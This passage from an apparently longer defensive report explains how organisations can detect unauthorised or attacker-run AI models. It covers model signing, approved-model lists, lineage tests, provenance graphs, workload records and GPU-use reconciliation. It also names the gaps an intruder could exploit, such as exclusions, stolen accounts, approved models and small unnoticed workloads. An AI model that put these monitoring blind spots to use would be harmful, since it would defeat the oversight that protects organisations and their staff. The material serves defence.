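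Darktrace, a security company, gives an example from attacks on Macs that involved no AI. Infected machines repeatedly sent data to rarely used addresses, with unusual encryption settings and in ways that differed from each machine's normal behaviour. Darktrace considered each signal weak, but found them convincing when they occurred together over time and on several devices. Darktrace is describing its own product's successes, so its account doesn't show how often similar combinations turned out to be harmless.

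Waiting for more evidence is another way to combine signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. But waiting gives a real intruder more time, and repeated alarms from one machine may all have the same cause. A developer's agent that sets off the password rule on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, and ten such alarms are hardly better evidence than one. A different kind of alarm would be more informative.

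### The cost of a false alarm

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, the 2,002 alarms in the invented company would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The 22 alarms that remain after a good second signal would take less than two hours, so a precision of 8% is tolerable in terms of analyst time.

Axelsson worried that people stop believing alarms long before they run out of time to check them. He had no experiments from computer security, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. In the invented company, about 11 of every 12 remaining alarms are false, so an analyst who has closed 20 false ones may not look closely at the next alarm.

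The right response depends on how much it would harm an innocent person. An analyst can read the commands from 22 machines without disturbing anyone. Automatically disconnecting all 22 would stop about 20 people from working to cut off fewer than two attackers. That might be justified if there were signs that ransomware was about to start, but it would be hard to justify for an unfamiliar model file.

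Canale and Soulis expect that users would stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupted every software build with an on-screen notice. Their own detector repeats its notice at every hourly scan while an unapproved tool is present, even after the user has acknowledged it. They recommend running the detector silently at first to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools.

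Monitoring also affects staff who never set off an alarm. Hourly scans build a record of when each person works with an AI tool, even if the detector never reads a prompt. Canale and Soulis advise organisations subject to European data protection law to assume they need a formal assessment of the risks to employees. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

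Staff who find the controls unreasonable may work around them. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 1,005 workers at large US companies. About a quarter said they had used a personal device or account to reach AI tools that their employer had restricted, according to Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*. The company's endpoint detection can't examine a model on a personal laptop.

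A security team can also reduce repeated false alarms by excluding machines or programs it has already checked. This works well for a developer whose agent does the same harmless thing every day. But an intruder who later takes over that developer's machine benefits from the same exclusion, so each exclusion should cover only one action by one program, and preferably expire after a few weeks.

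## What do records of model origin and workload ownership add?

An analyst can close an alarm about a running model much faster by looking up which model it is, who started it and why. Model provenance is the record of who released a model file and whether anyone has altered it since. It is unrelated to a system provenance graph, which links events on a machine to the processes that caused them. Organisations that run AI on shared servers can also keep ownership records, which connect each job to a person and a purpose.

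### Signing a model, step by step

Model signing lets a recipient check that a model comes from the expected publisher and that nobody has changed it on the way. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works like this:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the files for splitting text into tokens.
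2. The publisher writes the hashes into a list, the manifest. Each entry pairs a file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret that nobody else should have. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest, which exposes any change to a listed file.
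5. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, which exposes a forged manifest.

Anyone can create a pair of keys, so checking a model's signature helps only if the recipient knows whose key to expect. The publisher can use a certificate from a company's own certificate authority, or sign with Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online identity so that the publisher doesn't have to look after a long-lived key. With Sigstore, the recipient specifies which identity must have signed the model and which login provider must have confirmed that identity.

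The software is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the format. But the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classes the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

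Some organisations that could check signatures seem not to. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines Kubernetes, a system that many organisations use to run software on clusters of computers. Kubernetes can block a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs) from starting if its signature is wrong. But a component inside the container usually downloads the model from a storage address later, after Kubernetes has allowed the container to start. Nothing checks the downloaded bytes unless someone has set up a check by hand.

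Kliukovkin proposed that the component that downloads a model should check it against a hash fixed in advance or require a signature from an allowed publisher. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. Hashing the model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

A check like this would stop the cluster's serving platform from loading an unapproved model, and each refusal would give the security team something to investigate. It wouldn't stop an intruder who bypasses the platform and starts a runtime from a shell. It also happens only once, so it can't catch later changes to the model.

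### Bills of materials and approved-model lists

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what an AI system contains, such as its models, datasets and software components. CycloneDX and SPDX are two formats for it. Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the body that develops internet standards, that both formats record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Whoever writes the inventory can therefore name any parent model they like. The inventory is still useful when a model turns out to have a flaw, because the organisation can look up which of its systems contain that model.

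A list of approved models is more directly useful for detection. Each entry needs the model's hash, its source, the person who approved it, and the machines or teams that may run it. Ollama names each weights file after its hash, so a rough check against the list needs only a folder listing. A careful check requires recomputing the hash, since anyone can rename a file.

### A genuine model in the wrong hands

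Signing is limited as a way to find attackers because a valid signature shows that a file is genuine, and an attacker may want to use a genuine open-weight model. The Toronto worm ran on one without further training. The model that comes with Chrome is also genuine, and an intruder who uses it leaves its hash unchanged.

Signing mainly protects against someone tampering with a model that the company relies on. It can help find an attacker's model running onsite only by ruling out legitimate models. In the invented company from the previous section, 2,000 machines run a legitimate model and 2 run an attacker's. If 1,900 of the legitimate machines run a listed model in a permitted place, the security team can set them aside. That leaves 102 machines if both attacker models are unlisted, and about 2% of those machines run an attacker's model, compared with 0.1% before.

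But if one of the attackers has taken over a developer's machine and uses the approved model there, the team sets that machine aside as well and finds only one attacker among 101 machines. When a model is on the approved list, the team can reasonably ignore its presence, but it should still check the commands that follow.

A record of origin doesn't establish that a model works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) found that 7 of 305 eligible model versions in the official Ollama library did not function. Five of the seven exactly matched the researchers' own rebuilds, so they were already broken when they were built, not corrupted later.

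### When the hash changes

Hashes also have a more practical problem. Most people who run a model locally use a quantized copy, often made by a third party, and its hash is completely different from that of the file the developer signed. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, also changes the hash.

In principle, a defender could quantize the signed original again and check whether the result matches the suspicious file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether public models come with enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained suitable files. None of these recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion), and only 19 stated the release of llama.cpp. By comparison, volunteers can rebuild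 over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files.

The missing details matter because they can affect rounding. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change the scale the quantizer chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. On four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the common 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each block of weights, 7 of 8 target files matched on ordinary PC processors and 5 of 8 on ARM processors.

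One compiler setting produced identical files on all the platforms tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could fix much of this with little loss of quality. Until they do, an organisation is better off approving specific quantized files by hash. A matching hash shows that a file on a laptop is the one the organisation approved, but not that whoever made the file converted the original model faithfully.

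### Recognising a model's family

Lineage tests are meant to identify a model's parent even after its hash has changed. They matter because documentation is often missing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage.

Their tool, modelDNA, compares samples of the weights themselves. It reads about half a million weights from each large block, always at the same positions, so that two models of the same shape line up. One of its four measures is the cosine similarity between the samples a and b:

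similarity = sum of (aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√(sum of aᵢ²) × √(sum of bᵢ²))

A value near 1 means the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file and no GPU.

In a test on real models, modelDNA identified the correct parent model in 13 of 13 cases and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true false positive rate could be nearly 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the benchmark is small, that someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat several of the measures, and that the method can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers without inheriting its weights.

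Other tests run the model and examine its internal states. Those that give two models the same inputs and compare their states can make unrelated models look related. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, although an existing test treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. One small Qwen model scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against its own fine-tuned version (0.674). Models that learn from similar text apparently end up with similar internal states, whoever trained them.

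Tang and colleagues therefore measure how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. They report that this method separates related from unrelated models and still works after fine-tuning, quantization and merging, which combines the weights of several models.

A defender who can query a suspicious model server but can't read its files might identify the model from its predictions instead. *TokenPrint* (2026) asks a model 250 fixed knowledge questions and records the tokens it rates most likely. The similarity score for two models is the number of tokens their lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. If each model lists five tokens and they share four, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, but two different models scored as high as 0.81, only 0.01 below the lowest-scoring copy.

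If a security team finds an unknown 5-gigabyte model file on an office PC, a lineage test can suggest which model it is and roughly how capable it is, but not whether the team should approve it. The better a test recognises a model after fine-tuning, the less it reveals about what the fine-tuning changed. A version trained to help with break-ins would still match the legitimate model it was based on. For 4-bit copies, modelDNA can't reliably tell plain quantization from light fine-tuning.

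### From a model's process to its commands

Once the team has identified the model, a system provenance graph can help show what it did. *PIDSMaker* (2026) defines each point in the graph as a process, a file or a network connection. Each arrow is an interaction, such as a process reading a file, and has a time and a type. The graph comes from the operating system's logs.

For the office workstation in the first section, part of the graph might look like this:

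1. A program that arrived by email starts a runtime and an agent.
2. The runtime reads a 5-gigabyte model file.
3. The agent exchanges data with the runtime's local port.
4. The agent starts a shell.
5. The shell reads a file of saved passwords.
6. The agent contacts the runtime again, then starts another shell, which connects to a server.

An analyst who starts from the password file can follow the arrows backwards to the agent and the email, then forwards to the server. A list of alarms sorted by time would contain the same events, mixed in with everything else the machine did that morning. The graph also shows the loop, because contact with the runtime precedes each shell. A coding assistant's graph would have the same loop, so the email, the password file and the server are better evidence of an attack.

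Tracing becomes harder when several programs share a runtime. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, describe a problem called dependency explosion, in which a long-running process with many connections makes almost everything appear related. Ollama could easily be such a process. If it has answered both an intruder's agent and a developer's editor, a simple backward trace runs from the agent through Ollama to the editor and every file the editor has opened. Analysts can limit this spread by ending the trace at the runtime or by matching each request with its reply.

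Containers cause another difficulty because Linux can give the same process one number inside a container and another outside it. In *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) match these numbers and group each program's operations by the file or connection they affect. Their detector achieved an F1 score of 98.64% with a simple classifier. A provenance graph of a containerised runtime would need the same kind of matching to attach commands to the right process, although their detector isn't based on one.

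### What the graphs cost

Storage seems manageable. *ProHunter* (2026) compresses its graphs to between 3 and 25 megabytes a day and processes five minutes of logs in 0.67 seconds. If the storage figures are for a single machine, 10,000 machines would produce 30 to 250 gigabytes a day.

False alarms are the bigger problem. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, applied a graph-based detector to public records from one computer, which logged 41 million events over 11 days during a staged attack exercise. The detector found all three labelled attacks about 140 seconds after they began, but it also raised 109 false alarms a day. When Canale limited the detector to ten false alarms a day, it found none of the attacks. It was not designed for this kind of data, so detectors built for it may do better.

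Sun and colleagues tested three specialised detectors on records from the same exercise and found average precision of 0.4%, 0.6% and 32%. In one part of the data, fewer than 50 of the more than 800,000 points in the graph were malicious. A detector that caught all of those but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would still raise about 800 false alarms, which is the base-rate problem again. Sun and colleagues' own system, which uses a language model to help read the logs as text, reached 98% precision on this data and 69% on another dataset.

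The exercise took place in 2018, before language models could run an intrusion, so these results don't show how well the detectors would recognise an agent. For now, a graph is probably more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one.

### A personal job that loads a production model

A graph of one machine can't show whether a job had permission to use a model, because that takes records from several systems. Canale studied this in a simulated company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources and includes 26 types of attack.

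In one attack, an employee's personal evaluation job loads the production checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that the company uses in its products. The log of the AI processors shows that a job loaded a checkpoint, which is normal for an evaluation job. The storage system's log shows which account opened which file, and the production service normally opens this file. The problem appears only when someone joins the two logs and looks up who owns the job.

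Canale classes this as an attempt to steal the model. An intruder who wanted to use a stolen account to run a powerful model inside the network would presumably leave similar records.

The detectors in the study combine weak signals into a risk score for each person, device or service:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

A signal with a weight of 0.5 raises an account's risk from 0.4 to 0.7, the level at which two different signals together trigger an alarm. Frequent signals get a lower weight, and the risk halves every six hours. The graph version also passes 40% of a signal's weight to connected accounts and machines. The formula treats signals as independent, which they may not be.

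Connecting the records helped most with attacks that crossed several systems. With ten false alarms allowed per day, recall rose from 62% to 81% on those attacks, but only from 63% to 66% on attacks within a single system. Without the inventory of who owns which device, one of the detectors raised 64% more false alarms.

Detection is easier in the simulation than in a real company, because every simulated system keeps logs and every identifier matches. The checkpoint job is also one of ten attack types that Canale added after tuning the detection rules. The tuned graph method's recall was only 30% across those ten, compared with 97% for the attacks the rules were written for. On real login records from a single source, the study's detectors found the intruders only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

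### What to record about each workload

An organisation can benefit from ownership records without an elaborate detector. It can start by recording a few facts about every AI job and checking whether they are consistent with each other.

| Field | Where it comes from | What might look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Job scheduler and staff directory | The account belongs to someone who has left |
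| Job and purpose | Job scheduler | A short evaluation has run for three weeks |
| Container image | Cluster records | Nobody in the organisation built this program |
| Model hash | Storage or serving platform | The model isn't on the list, or not for this team |
| GPU-hours | Job scheduler and, separately, hardware telemetry | A GPU was busy with no job assigned to it |
| Connections | Network records | A model job logs in to office computers |

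Connections are probably the most useful field for detecting an onsite attacker model. An intruder can copy the name and container of an ordinary job, but it still has to connect to other machines to attack them.

The records need to be stored where an intruder on the cluster can't change them. A separate log server can accept new entries from the cluster but refuse requests to edit or delete old ones. The log server and the cluster should have separate administrator accounts, or one stolen password could give an intruder access to both.

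The server can also include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An intruder who controls the log server could rebuild the whole chain, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest hash to another system. Sun and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logging of this general kind because their detector assumes that nobody has altered the logs. Such logging doesn't protect against false readings from a compromised machine.

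### Twenty-four missing hours

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statement. Suppose the scheduler on a 64-GPU cluster assigned 1,180 GPU-hours to jobs in one day, but hardware telemetry shows that the GPUs were busy for 1,204. The 24 unexplained GPU-hours are equivalent to one GPU running all day.

The 24 GPU-hours could also come from 24 GPUs that each ran an hour over, perhaps because jobs were slow to shut down. The difference is only 2% of the busy time, so the two systems may just count partial hours differently. The team needs to know which GPUs were busy and when, because 24 hours on a single GPU with no job assigned to it would be hard to explain as rounding.

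Comparing totals can also understate unexplained use, because people often reserve a GPU and leave it idle for a while. If the GPUs were idle for 60 of the 1,180 assigned hours, jobs account for only 1,120 busy hours. The unexplained use is then 1,204 − 1,120 = 84 hours, or three and a half GPUs running all day. With enough idle reservations, the two totals could match while an intruder used several GPUs. The comparison should therefore cover each GPU separately, in periods of an hour or less.

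Reconciliation misses an intruder who submits a job through the scheduler with a stolen account, because the scheduler's records then cover every hour used. A weekly message sent to each account owner, listing their jobs, takes seconds to read, and the owner may well notice one they never started. The message should go to an address that the intruder can't read with the stolen account.

An intruder who sends prompts to the company's existing model server creates no job, so the team has to rely on the server's request log. A small model that runs for a few minutes a day would also go unnoticed among ordinary measurement errors.

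### Where the records run out

These checks work best on a managed cluster, where a scheduler assigns the GPUs, models come from central storage, and one team runs the platform. Most of the fields they need already exist in some form, and the main work is to join them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) includes maturity levels for signing, which may help an organisation introduce it gradually.

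Records are harder to keep for research groups, which download new models every week and may save dozens of versions from a single fine-tuning run, each with its own hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a model needs measuring and signing again after fine-tuning, even though only part of it has changed. Researchers won't do that by hand for short-lived experiments. It is more realistic for the training platform to record the parent model, the owner and the new hash automatically whenever it saves a version. The group can then reserve strict approval for models that leave the research cluster.

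Laptops have no scheduler, and usually nobody records what their processors are supposed to be doing. The security team can compare model files with the approved list and look up who uses the machine, but it has no record to check GPU use against. If an approved model starts running on a developer's laptop at 3 a.m., the quickest check may be to ask the developer, preferably by telephone, since an intruder on the laptop could answer a chat message.
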